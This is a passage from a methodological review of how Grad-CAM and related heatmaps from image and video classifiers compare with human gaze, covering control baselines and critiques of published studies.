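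Suppose the guitarist fills 20 of the 100 cells in a frame. Grad-CAM has a value of 3 in the ten cells around the guitar, 1 in the ten around the head and 0 elsewhere. The gaze map has a value of 3 around the head, 1 around the guitar and 0 elsewhere. Over the whole frame, the maps correlate at 0.52, which looks like moderate agreement. Within the body, they correlate at −1. A plain mask that gives every cell of the body the same value correlates with the gaze map at 0.87, although it contains no information about what matters in playing the guitar.

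Masks do just as well with real gaze. In Christian and colleagues' other task, people chose someone in a photograph and described what that person was paying attention to. A mask covering everyone in the picture reached 98% of the human ceiling, more than any of the trained networks. It still reached 92% after the correction for the centre, so a centre map cannot replace the mask as a control.

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) found the same problem when they compared Grad-CAM with the recorded gaze of five radiologists on 91 chest X-rays. One radiologist's map correlated with the average of the other four at 0.632. A plain mask of the lung region reached 0.637, and the best Grad-CAM map reached 0.437.

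They then subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays, which they had aligned to the lungs. This lowered the mask's score to −0.187 and the radiologists' to 0.028, while Grad-CAM scored 0.029 on a network with a built-in attention mechanism. They concluded that heatmaps can match a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. The evidence for this is thin, because the correction left almost no agreement even between radiologists. A random map would score about zero, and the 95% interval for both results runs from 0.002 to 0.055. Shuffled AUC still separated the radiologists, who scored 0.558, from Grad-CAM, which scored 0.529.

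In video, motion can pick out the body without a mask. An analyst can make a motion map from the size of the optical flow in each cell, after subtracting camera movement so that a pan across the stage doesn't give the whole background high values. If the motion map matches gaze as well as Grad-CAM does, the network may still rely on the moving player, but the comparison isn't evidence of anything more specific. Clips with several moving people are more informative because the network has to separate the guitarist from the drummer. For a clip with one person, the analyst can calculate the correlation using only the cells that cover the body, although a 7 by 7 grid may have too few of them to distinguish the hand from the face.

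### Features that the two models share

DeepGaze II's features come from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many action classifiers start from weights trained on the same collection. If that training makes both networks respond strongly to guitars, Grad-CAM and DeepGaze II may both highlight a guitar that viewers ignore. Video gaze models have a similar problem. SalFoM, for instance, builds on a large general-purpose video network that an action classifier could also start from.

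These underlying features have a large effect on predicted gaze. Kümmerer and colleagues tested what made DeepGaze II better than DeepGaze I, and the largest single improvement came from replacing the features of AlexNet, an older object-recognition network, with those of VGG-19. The two versions also made some of the same mistakes, such as missing a shop sign, distorted by perspective, that people looked at. Kümmerer and colleagues suggest that neither object-recognition network had suitable features for such text, or that it was too rare in the gaze data for the models to learn its importance. If the features were missing, an action classifier built on VGG-19 would probably miss the sign too. Its heatmap and the predicted gaze map would then match in giving the sign little weight, even though people looked at it.

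Training a network to recognise objects, without any gaze data, can produce a map that resembles human gaze. In *Saliency for Free*, Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues (2021) added a small branch to an object-recognition network. The branch produced a single map that amplified the network's features more in some places than others. They trained the branch on ImageNet solely to improve classification, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then compared the maps with recorded gaze on five collections of images and found them competitive with maps from models trained on gaze.

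This may be a real similarity between people and networks, since people often look at objects and a network has to find an object to classify it. But it makes agreement on the guitar clip less informative. Grad-CAM and DeepGaze could both highlight the guitar because both learned to find objects in training, even if people recognise the action mainly from the movement of the hand.

Shared features are a problem only where DeepGaze is wrong, because a heatmap that agrees with a correct prediction also agrees with the viewers' gaze. DeepGaze MR's results on SalTempto suggest that DeepGaze could often be wrong on action clips.

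The best test is to score the same Grad-CAM maps against both recorded and predicted gaze on a sample of clips, using the same blur and enough viewers to avoid a patchy map of recorded gaze. If the Grad-CAM maps match predicted gaze clearly better than recorded gaze, shared features are a likely reason.

Without gaze recordings, the analyst can change the gaze model's backbone, the pretrained network that supplies its features. Suppose there are two classifiers and two gaze models, and each classifier shares a backbone with a different gaze model. If agreement averages 0.48 for the two pairs that share a backbone and 0.41 for the two that don't, the shared backbone accounts for about 0.07. Each classifier and each gaze model appears once in both averages, so the difference can't result from one gaze model being better overall or one classifier having smoother heatmaps.

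This test can miss features that both backbones learned from the same photographs. A gaze model that calculates contrast directly from the image has no learned features, but it predicts gaze less well. On Sirotkina's news images, the better of two such models had a centre-corrected AUC of 0.522, compared with 0.534 for DeepGaze IIE. Lower agreement with a contrast model could therefore reflect its poorer predictions, so the analyst should report how well each gaze model predicts recorded gaze.

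### A set of controls

Two further controls change the Grad-CAM map instead of replacing it. One computes the map for an action that the clip does not show, such as "swimming" for the guitar clip. If this map agrees with gaze as well as the map for "playing guitar" does, the agreement does not depend on the evidence for the network's decision. The chosen action should be unrelated to the one shown, since a map for "playing bass guitar" could correctly highlight the same hand. Grad-CAM may produce a blank map for an unrelated action, and the analyst should count clips where this happens separately.

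Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that, before the correction for the centre, Grad-CAM maps for the findings their standard network considered present had a correlation of 0.252 with gaze. Maps averaged over all 14 labels, most of which usually don't apply to a given X-ray, had a correlation of 0.437. The researchers suggest the averaged maps matched gaze better because radiologists have to search for every abnormality, including those that turn out to be absent. Averaging also makes a map smoother, which may account for part of the increase.

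The other control runs Grad-CAM on an untrained network with the same architecture. Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to test whether attribution methods depend on what a network has learned. Here, the untrained network's heatmap shows how much agreement with gaze comes from the architecture and from enlarging the heatmap's grid.

A control gaze map should come from another clip, because viewers may keep looking at the same part of the frame throughout a video. It should also come from the same time point in that clip, because Agrawal and colleagues observed that gaze starts in the centre. The table assumes that the analyst scores every control on the same clips as Grad-CAM. None of these controls can rule out agreement caused by features shared with the gaze model, so recorded gaze or a second backbone is still necessary.

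| Control | How to make it | What it rules out if Grad-CAM does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Centre map | Average the gaze on many other clips | Agreement that comes only from heat in the middle of the frame |
| Gaze map from another clip | Score the same heatmap against gaze on an unrelated clip | Agreement due to smoothness, framing and viewing habits common to all clips |
| Motion map | Measure optical flow in each cell and subtract camera movement | Agreement that any motion detector would achieve |
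| Object mask | Give every cell of the person or main object the same value | Agreement that comes only from finding the person or object |
| Map for a wrong class | Run Grad-CAM on the same clip for an unrelated action | Agreement that is the same whichever action the map is meant to explain |
| Map from an untrained network | Run Grad-CAM on the same design with random weights | Agreement that comes from the network's layout, the enlarged grid or simple contrast in the picture |

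## What studies of video have found

Studies that score a video classifier's Grad-CAM maps against predicted gaze are very hard to find. The closest studies differ from this comparison in at least one way. Most use another kind of heatmap, several use networks that process one frame at a time, and nearly all use recorded rather than predicted gaze. Their conclusions vary widely. In one study, on some scores, a network's heatmaps match viewers' gaze almost as well as other viewers' gaze does. In another, more than half the time, the gaze falls outside the regions the network relies on.

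### A network and DeepGaze on the same frames

In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Skorheim and colleagues (2021) used both an attribution method and DeepGaze II on frames from DR(eye)VE, a collection of dashcam footage with the recorded gaze of people driving real cars. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Grad-CAM. The network was VGG16, an image network, with a new final layer that estimated the car's steering and speed from a single frame.

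They scored these heatmaps and DeepGaze II's maps against the driver's gaze on 56,266 frames, but did not score the two kinds of map against each other. For comparison, they included spectral residual, a simple method that finds areas with unusual spatial frequencies, and two versions of the network that had not learned to drive. Their main score was cosine similarity, which resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract the means:

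$$\cos(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_i P_iQ_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2\,\sum_i Q_i^2}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 for maps without negative values. The table gives the median for all frames and for frames that annotators marked as showing an attentive or inattentive driver.

| Heatmap | All frames | Attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0065 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 | 0.0132 | 0.0142 |
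| Network with random weights | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0096 |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0114 |
| Network trained on driving | 0.0133 | 0.0134 | 0.0130 |

The driving network and DeepGaze II tied overall. DeepGaze II did better when drivers were inattentive, and the driving network did very slightly better when they were attentive. Hwu and colleagues suggest that inattentive drivers look at whatever stands out, while attentive drivers look at what the task requires.

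Training on driving changed only the final layer, which has 1,026 parameters, so the score rose from 0.0111 to 0.0133 because the network weighted the same feature maps differently. In one frame, the driver was looking at a traffic light that was almost invisible in the pretrained network's heatmap but prominent in the driving network's. However, the network with random weights reached 69% of the driving network's score, so much of the agreement did not depend on training.

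The study has no centre map, although the researchers noticed that drivers looked towards the centre in many frames. The scores are also suspiciously low. If gaze is spread evenly over part of the frame, a flat map's cosine similarity to it equals the square root of the fraction of the frame that the gaze covers. For a flat map to score only 0.0133, the gaze would have to cover about 370 of the frame's two million pixels. Gaze maps normally cover far more pixels, so either all the methods missed the gaze badly or something went wrong with the scaling.

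The study reports rank correlations from 788 to 1,579, which must be on the wrong scale because a correlation cannot exceed 1. On that measure, the driving network did worse than the one with random weights. At best, the study shows how the methods rank on cosine similarity.

### Class activation maps and recorded gaze

Class activation maps weight the last feature maps by their connections to the chosen class, as Saliency Tubes does. They can be almost identical to Grad-CAM maps, so they provide the closest evidence among studies of attribution methods.

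In *Weakly Supervised Visual-Auditory Fixation Prediction with Multigranularity Perception*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to train gaze models without recording anyone's gaze. They trained classifiers on 4,143 clips with sound, in 28 categories, and used the classifiers' heatmaps in place of gaze maps. On AVAD, a separate set of videos with recorded gaze, the ordinary class activation map of a single-frame classifier had an AUC of 0.774. Its shuffled AUC, which corrects for viewers' tendency to look at the center, was only 0.545, so most of the apparent agreement probably came from heat near the middle of the frame.

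They give several reasons why these maps differ from gaze:

- **Broad evidence:** A deer's body helps a classifier rule out scenes without animals, so the map covers the body as well as the head. People look mainly at the head.
- **Motion and sound:** Both affect where people look, but most class activation maps use only the picture.
- **Memory:** In one clip, a dog had already appeared several times, so viewers looked at a hawk instead. The classifier saw only a few frames at a time, and its map still highlighted the dog.
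- **Context:** In another example, a road sign draws the eye when people see the frame alone, but a silver car can draw it instead when they know the rest of the video.

The results support the first reason most. When Wang and colleagues cropped each frame to the warm area and ran the single-frame classifier again, its map's AUC rose from 0.774 to 0.834, though the shuffled AUC was still only 0.574. Averaging the maps of three classifiers, which used the picture alone, the picture with motion and the picture with sound, raised the AUC only to 0.786. This average is a weak test of motion because the motion classifier saw only three consecutive frames. The team illustrates memory and context with examples but does not test them separately on viewers.

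Zhang, Crandall and colleagues (2022), in *Can Gaze Inform Egocentric Action Recognition?*, studied video filmed from the actor's viewpoint. Their dataset has 10,321 clips of people preparing meals, with 106 actions such as "cut onion" and a recording of where the cook looked. When they gave the cook's gaze to an I3D network as an additional input, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 66.1%. But accuracy did not change when they replaced the gaze with a flat map during testing. The network was not using the gaze, and the improvement came from the layers the researchers had added to combine the inputs. In *Integrating Human Gaze into Attention for Egocentric Activity Recognition*, the version of I3D that used gaze during testing had the lowest accuracy in the comparison.

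Zhang and colleagues used their best network for video and optical flow to make class activation maps for the correct action, then measured how often the cook's gaze fell inside the warm area of the map. It did so 48.6% of the time when the threshold for "warm" was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 42.0% of the time when the threshold was 0.95. They call this overlap extremely low and conclude that gaze often misses the regions related to the action.

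The percentages do not establish this, because the paper does not give the size of the warm area. A hit rate of 48.6% would be almost five times the rate expected from random gaze if the warm area covered a tenth of the frame, but no better than chance if it covered half. Raising the threshold shrinks the area, yet it removed only about one hit in seven. Either the cooks' gaze was concentrated on the warmest part of the map, which would be strong agreement, or the maps had large areas of nearly maximal heat. Scoring the same maps against gaze from another clip would help show which explanation is right.

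The researchers used the maps to weight the network's features and got 95% of the actions right, which they offered as evidence that the maps show the right regions. But they had made each map for the correct action, so the map could pass information about the answer to the network. The result therefore does not show that the maps pick out the regions a network needs when the correct action is not given in advance.

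The finding that the network didn't use gaze is firmer, but gaze may still have fallen on the same regions the network relied on. If the network had already found the knife and the onion, gaze would add nothing by pointing to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that an experienced cook doesn't need to look at a familiar object, and that gaze may move to the next object before the hands do. They recommend recording tasks of varying difficulty, and filming the same person more than once, to see how gaze changes with practice.

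### People who watch in order to name the action

Mathe and Sminchisescu (2013), in *Actions in the Eye*, recorded where people looked while watching clips from two datasets used to train action classifiers. Hollywood-2 has 1,707 clips from 69 films, showing 12 kinds of action, such as answering a phone or shaking hands. UCF Sports has 150 clips, mostly from television, showing nine kinds of action, such as diving and golf. Twelve people had to pick the actions in each clip from a list, and four watched without a task. Those twelve answered almost perfectly, and their most common mistake was to leave out one of several actions in the same clip.

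The task made less difference to gaze than the researchers expected from earlier work. They limit this conclusion to the clips and actions they studied, and the free-viewing group had only four people. Film directors and sports broadcasters frame a scene so that the action is easy to follow, which may lead both groups to look at the same things. For edited clips like these, training a gaze model on free viewing may be less of a problem than experiments with still pictures suggest. The result may not extend to unedited video, where viewers have more to choose from.

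Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, used these recordings to test action classifiers. They list 19 viewers, of whom twelve identified actions, four identified the context and three had no task. Each classifier had one stream for ordinary frames, another for optical flow, and an attention map that gave some places more weight than others. In some versions, the network learned the map during training. In another, the researchers calculated a map afterwards by squaring the activations at each place and summing them across the channels. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, this one is the same for every class.

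The learned maps had a shuffled AUC of 0.64 to 0.75 and the calculated maps 0.64 to 0.73, so both matched gaze better than a shared bias toward the centre would explain. Human gaze maps scored 0.86 to 0.92, but this is not a proper human ceiling, because Lai and colleagues put the recorded gaze into the network as its attention map and then compared that map with the same recordings.

They also scored the maps separately for clips the network classified correctly and clips it misclassified. For the map from a late layer, the shuffled AUC on Hollywood-2 was 0.716 for correctly classified clips and 0.713 for misclassified ones. On UCF Sports, the figures were 0.721 and 0.759, although only about 15 of the 47 test clips were misclassified. If the same holds for Grad-CAM, an analyst cannot use a heatmap's agreement with gaze to tell whether the network classified a clip correctly.

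When the team used the viewers' gaze as the attention map, accuracy on UCF Sports was 91.5%, compared with 83.0% for the best learned map, a difference of four clips. On Hollywood-2, gaze helped when applied early in the network but not when applied late. Training the attention map to imitate gaze made no difference to accuracy in three of four tests, compared with the same type of map without gaze training, and lowered it from 78.7% to 61.7% in the fourth.

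Lai and colleagues conclude that similarity to human gaze is not the key to recognising actions correctly. However, the UCF Sports result suggests that viewers' gaze can contain useful information, whereas the kitchen network did not use the cook's gaze. Viewers trying to name an action have a reason to look at whatever identifies it, but the cook already knows the action and looks at whatever the next movement requires.

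### Attention weights in transformers

The highest agreement comes from a study of memory rather than action recognition. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer to predict how memorable a clip is, meaning the share of people who recognise it when they see it again. They gave the transformer image features from five or seven frames per clip and used its last-layer attention weights as the heatmap. They also recorded the gaze of 20 people who pressed a key whenever a clip repeated. Ten watched 140 different three-second clips from Memento10K, and ten watched 140 different seven-second clips from VideoMem.

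The researchers measured a human ceiling by randomly dividing each clip's viewers into two groups and comparing the groups' gaze. For the baseline, they compared the groups' gaze on different clips. The last column of the table gives the network's score as a share of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling.

| | Network and people | Two groups, same clip | Two groups, different clips | Share |
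|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10K, AUC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 95% |
| Memento10K, Pearson correlation | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 91% |
| Memento10K, NSS | 1.95 | 3.07 | 0.84 | 50% |
| VideoMem, AUC | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 136% |
| VideoMem, Pearson correlation | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 100% |
| VideoMem, NSS | 2.00 | 3.12 | 0.23 | 61% |

The network therefore covers between half the distance and more than all of it, depending on the score. Each group had only five viewers, and the researchers blurred each fixation by only about one degree of visual angle, so most of a group's map was empty. If the other group looked just outside a blurred fixation, the AUC dropped sharply. The network's map is smoother and avoids this penalty, which is probably why it exceeded the ceiling. NSS is higher for maps with narrow peaks at the fixations, and people scored well above the network on it.

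Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps and gaze agreed because both favour the centre of the frame. They scored each clip's heatmap against gaze on that clip and on other clips, then found the percentile of the same-clip score. The network's average percentile was 82.9 on Memento10K and 88.9 on VideoMem. A round spot in the middle of the frame reached 76.2 and 68.5. Because the spot is the same for every clip, it should average about the 50th percentile, so the percentiles are probably too high. The network's lead over the spot, 6.7 points on Memento10K and 20.4 on VideoMem, is a better guide. It suggests that the network matched something specific to the clips, more clearly on VideoMem.

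The correlation between the network and people was 0.58 for simple Memento10K clips and 0.52 for complex ones. The overall figure was 0.46, which cannot be an average of the two, so the researchers must have calculated it differently. Differences of a few hundredths between the network and the ceiling therefore mean little.

The study also used DeepGaze, but to select clips rather than to score the heatmaps. The two groups of viewers agreed most in the first frames of a clip, perhaps because everyone started by looking at the centre. To check this, the researchers used DeepGaze to find the quarter of clips whose opening frames were likely to draw gaze away from the centre. Early agreement was even stronger on those clips, so starting at the centre does not explain it. Most of the network's attention was also on the opening frames, even when the researchers reversed the clip and those frames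 came last.

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2024), in *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, tested how training affects the match. They trained 36 image transformers on the same photographs. Half learned to name the labelled object, as most classifiers do. The other half learned by DINO, which uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. They then showed the networks film and television clips one frame at a time and compared them with gaze recordings from 104 people who had watched 77 seconds of short clips and 63 adults who had watched selections from 200 longer ones.

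Each layer of these transformers has six attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. Yamamoto and colleagues treated the highest point of each head's attention map as its fixation and measured how far the sequence of fixations was from the typical viewer's. The best five heads of each 12-layer DINO network were about as close to the typical viewer as adults without autism were (p = 0.10 for the difference). The networks trained on labels had the same architecture as the DINO networks but were significantly further from the typical viewer.

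The result applies only to the five heads closest to human gaze, which the researchers selected from the 72 in a 12-layer network. In the layers that matched gaze best, 24 of the 144 heads they examined concentrated on faces, 92 covered whole bodies or objects, and 28 covered the background. The selection carried over fairly well to the second group's clips. For dramas, the heads' distances from human gaze correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with their distances on the first set. The correlation was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films, which had no human characters.

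Even the face heads did not match how people's gaze shifted over time. In a six-second conversation between two boys, adults switched between the boys' faces four times, while the heads stayed mostly on one boy. An image network processes each frame separately, so it cannot use mouth movement to identify who is speaking. The heads also spent 92% of the time on faces, compared with 65% for adults.

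### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways at once, so their scores cannot show which difference matters most.

| Study | Whose gaze | What the network does | Heatmap | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwu and colleagues | Drivers | Estimates steering and speed from one frame | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Untrained network |
| Wang and colleagues | Viewers of videos with sound | Classifies clips from one to three frames | Class activation map | Shuffled AUC |
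| Zhang and colleagues | Cooks | Classifies the cook's action | Class activation map | None for the overlap |
| Lai and colleagues | Viewers, mostly naming the action | Classifies the action | Learned or calculated attention | Shuffled AUC, information gain |
| Kumar and colleagues | Viewers looking for repeated clips | Predicts memorability | Attention weights | Centre map, gaze from other clips, human ceiling |
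| Yamamoto and colleagues | Viewers of film and television | Represents or classifies single images | Peaks of selected attention heads | Older saliency model, spread among viewers |

Viewpoint probably explains part of the difference between the kitchen footage and the other footage. A head-mounted camera turns with the actor's head, and the actor uses gaze to guide movement as well as to recognise objects. In film and sport, someone has already pointed the camera at the action. This increases the overlap between viewers' gaze and the classifier's evidence, but it also increases the overlap between gaze and any map that simply highlights the centre of the frame. None of these studies filmed the same actions from both viewpoints, so the size of the effect is unknown.

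Judging by Mathe and Sminchisescu's recordings, the viewer's task may matter less on edited clips than expected. It matters more whether the network and the person are doing related tasks. Kumar and colleagues gave both a task involving memory, and Hwu and colleagues found that training a network for driving brought its heatmaps closer to drivers' gaze on their main score. Neither study varied the people's task while keeping the footage and the network the same.

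The evidence that the kind of map matters is better, because some researchers changed the map while keeping the viewers the same. On Hollywood-2, Lai and colleagues' calculated map had a shuffled AUC of 0.640 early in the network and 0.713 late in it. Cropping raised the AUC of a class activation map by 0.06, and choosing different heads in a single DINO network could shift the heat from faces to the background. Unlike Grad-CAM, attention weights do not show whether information raised a class score, so high agreement between attention weights and gaze is no reason to expect high agreement for Grad-CAM on the same network.

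Using predicted gaze instead of recorded gaze could raise or lower a heatmap's measured agreement with human attention. In one of Hwu and colleagues' frames, the driver looked at a traffic light, while DeepGaze II also highlighted pedestrians and bicycles. A heatmap covering only the traffic light would match the driver's gaze more closely than it matched the prediction, while a heatmap covering every object would match the prediction more closely. Researchers could measure the effect on SalTempto by scoring one classifier's Grad-CAM maps against both recorded and predicted gaze.

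## What raises and lowers agreement in studies of images

Researchers working with still images can change one part of the comparison and keep the rest the same, which studies of video have rarely done. Some replace gaze with areas that people marked by hand, or Grad-CAM with another attribution method. These substitutions can change the agreement score as much as changing the network does.

### The viewers' task and the picture

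*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* compared three sets of human attention maps with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a convolutional network trained on photographs of places. To produce the first set, 25 people sorted 60 photographs into six categories by pressing a key while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then sorted the same photographs twice more, first deliberately looking at the areas that mattered most for their answer, and then outlining those areas with a mouse. Two of the categories, lighthouses and windmills, can be identified by a single object. Offices and dining rooms are identified by several objects together, and deserts and wheat fields have no identifying object.

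They used two scores. The Dice score measures how much the highest-valued 5% of each map overlaps with that of the other. Two areas placed at random would score 0.05 on average. The other score is the Pearson correlation between the two whole maps. Each cell of the table gives the Dice score with Grad-CAM, followed by the correlation.

| Human map | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
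| Gaze while sorting | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Deliberate looking | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
| Drawn outline | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |

Asking people to look at the relevant areas made little difference to how well their gaze matched Grad-CAM, except for a higher Dice score in indoor scenes. The outlines people drew matched Grad-CAM much better than their gaze did when measured by correlation, and for objects also when measured by Dice score. In photographs of lighthouses by the sea, people looked at boats but didn't outline them, and Grad-CAM didn't highlight them either. But Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at and outlined the upper part.

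The higher scores do not make outlines a better standard than gaze, because an analyst measuring agreement cannot justify choosing a human map on the grounds that it gives the highest agreement. People may also outline what defines the category rather than what they used to recognise it, and they disagree about where to draw the outlines. In indoor scenes, the combined outlines of all 25 people covered 74% of the picture, compared with 19% for their gaze.

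The two scores lead to different conclusions about how the type of picture affects agreement. The Dice score fell steeply from objects to landscapes, but the correlation with gaze was about the same for both. For outlines of landscapes, the Dice score was close to chance, while the correlation was as high as for objects. Landscapes therefore produced the least agreement only about which areas mattered most, since the maps were broadly similar but their hottest parts were in different places. Categories within each type also differed. Results for dining rooms were like those for objects because attention centred on the table, while results for offices were more like those for landscapes.

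*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of human measures on 25 photographs. In new experiments, people rated how informative small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The study also used existing gaze recordings of people who viewed the photographs freely, searched for a named object, or searched for whatever stood out. Maps from the three gaze tasks correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86, but maps from the memory task correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.17.

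Both studies suggest that, on photographs, changing the instructions to viewers alters the map less than replacing gaze with another kind of measurement. This is mildly reassuring for comparing Grad-CAM with a gaze model trained on free viewing. But the six categories in the sorting task were easy to tell apart at a glance. People distinguishing playing guitar from playing bass guitar would probably need to look at particular details.

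Viewing time also made little difference in the sorting task. When the researchers used only each person's first fixation, the average Dice score between gaze and Grad-CAM was 0.26 instead of 0.24. Van Dyck and colleagues used brief viewing to put people and networks in similar conditions. Their 420 images appeared to one side of the screen, so people had to move their eyes to look at them. In half the trials the image vanished after 150 milliseconds, and people chose one of twelve categories. The researchers analysed the first 150 milliseconds of gaze on each image, about the time a signal needs to pass once through the brain's visual areas. The networks, which also process an image in a single pass, had learned the same twelve categories.

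Agreement was higher for people and animals than for objects such as houses and beds. Difficulty had no clear effect. The heatmaps matched human gaze about as closely on 60 images that people recognised but both networks misclassified as on 145 images that people and both networks got right. Lai and colleagues found much the same for Hollywood-2 clips.

### The attribution method

Langlois and colleagues also varied the attribution method, applying six methods to networks of five designs, including AlexNet and a vision transformer. Three use guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient for every pixel but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The other three were Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and a related method that combines maps made at several image sizes. The team scored all the heatmaps against a single map of what the six human measures had in common.

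Guided backpropagation maps had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined human map, compared with 0.27 for Grad-CAM and two related methods. Networks with a built-in attention module reached 0.38. Across the human measures, the type of attribution method explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement, the architecture 25.3% and the training images 1.5%. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest networks in the test.

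The researchers chose the best amount of blur for each method, so differences in smoothness alone do not explain the gap. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of it, because blurring cannot add detail. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 25 photographs.

In a further experiment, people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds through a mask made from an attribution map, then picked the words that best described it. They did better when the mask came from the same photograph than when it came from another one. This was also true for Grad-CAM masks, but people did even better with guided backpropagation masks. Both sets of masks came from the same AlexNet, so the difference shows that guided backpropagation highlighted areas that were more useful to people, not that one network was more human-like than another. The network did not necessarily rely on those areas.

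The choice of heatmap method can change which network appears most human-like. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, a 2023 workshop paper, Morrison, Mehra and Perer compared two transformers (Swin and CaiT) and two convolutional networks on 100 photographs in which people had marked the areas relevant to the object's class. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions of a picture. The table gives the overlap between the heatmap and the area people marked, divided by the total area the two cover.

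| Network | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Swin had the best score with Grad-CAM and the worst with XRAI. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks match people better than transformers under XRAI, and that the opposite holds under Grad-CAM. The XRAI scores clearly support the first claim, but the Grad-CAM scores do not support the second. CaiT, the other transformer, scored lowest with Grad-CAM, and the two transformers averaged 0.18 compared with 0.20 for the convolutional networks. Only Swin's score suggests that transformers do better under Grad-CAM, and its lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant.

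Morrison and colleagues propose extending the test to many more images by using DeepGaze IIE to approximate human attention. This would save a great deal of work but replace marked areas with predicted gaze. In the sorting study, Grad-CAM's correlation with human maps of objects was 0.55 when the maps came from outlines and 0.31 when they came from gaze, so scores from the larger test would not be comparable with those in the table.

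### The network's architecture

Van Dyck and colleagues compared a standard network, ResNet18, with vNet, which is modelled on the human visual system. They trained both on the same images, divided each test image into 16 blocks, and checked whether the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the same block as people's average fixation. The blocks matched for 17.1% of the images with vNet and 11.7% with ResNet18, compared with 6.25% expected by chance.

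That baseline is too low, because nearly all the average fixations fell in the central blocks. If they all fell in the middle four, choosing one of those four at random would match a quarter of the time, more often than either network did. The hottest points were mostly central for vNet and closer to the edges for ResNet18. vNet's lead could therefore come from a tendency towards the centre rather than from finding the same features as people.

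A third network, a ResNet18 pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, classified 95.5% of the images correctly, compared with 90.0% for people. But its heatmaps agreed least with people's gaze.

Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture more carefully in a study of image captioning. A captioning network has an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time and gives some areas of the picture more weight for each word. The team paired each of two encoders, one convolutional and one transformer, with each of two decoders, one recurrent and one transformer. They trained all four networks with the same data and settings.

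The researchers compared the decoders' attention weights with gaze on 200 photographs. In the social task, 27 people described what someone was paying attention to, and in the scene task, 22 described the whole photograph. The table gives agreement as a percentage of the human ceiling, first for the social task and then for the scene task. The last two columns show how many of 196 areas each map effectively covered and how strongly the maps for the two tasks correlated.

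| Encoder and decoder | Agreement | Corrected for the centre | Areas covered | Correlation between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, recurrent | 89% / 89% | 68% / 54% | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, recurrent | 81% / 83% | 66% / 63% | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, transformer | 74% / 60% | 54% / 48% | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Transformer, transformer | 57% / 47% | 52% / 36% | 121–148 | 0.35 |
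| People | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |

Before the correction, the choice of decoder explained 43% of the variation in agreement and the choice of encoder 9%. The recurrent decoders matched gaze better, but their maps were almost flat and changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. The transformer decoders' maps were more concentrated and changed more between tasks than people's gaze did. Christian and colleagues suggest that the flat maps may have an advantage because people explore a photograph before deciding what to say, and a map that covers the whole image also covers those exploratory fixations.

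Correcting for centre bias weakens the conclusions about architecture. The recurrent decoders still led in all four comparisons, but their lead was no longer significant with the convolutional encoder in the scene task. The encoder's effect changed more. With a recurrent decoder in the scene task, the convolutional encoder led 89% to 83% before the correction but trailed 54% to 63% after it, because much of its apparent advantage came from heat in the middle of the picture.

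The same correction lowered the scene-task score of GBVS, a simple contrast-based gaze model, from 92% of the ceiling to 21%. Before the correction, GBVS had scored slightly higher than the best trained network. Its maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the centre map.

The transformer decoders also had more parameters and layers than the recurrent ones, so their lower agreement might not come from how they compute attention. Correcting for centre bias cannot remove the effect of these differences in size.

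Christian and colleagues also tested how well the attention maps predicted brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. The choice of encoder affected these predictions, but the decoder had no overall effect. The network that best matches gaze may therefore not be the one that best predicts brain activity. The tasks also differed between the two tests, since people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and reported whether they had seen it before.

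### Accuracy and training on human maps

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested whether more accurate networks rely on more human-like areas of an image, using 84 networks of the time. Their human maps came from ClickMe, an online game where players reveal the most informative parts of a picture until a network can name the object. For the attribution maps, they computed the gradient of the class score for every pixel, because this method worked the same way for every network.

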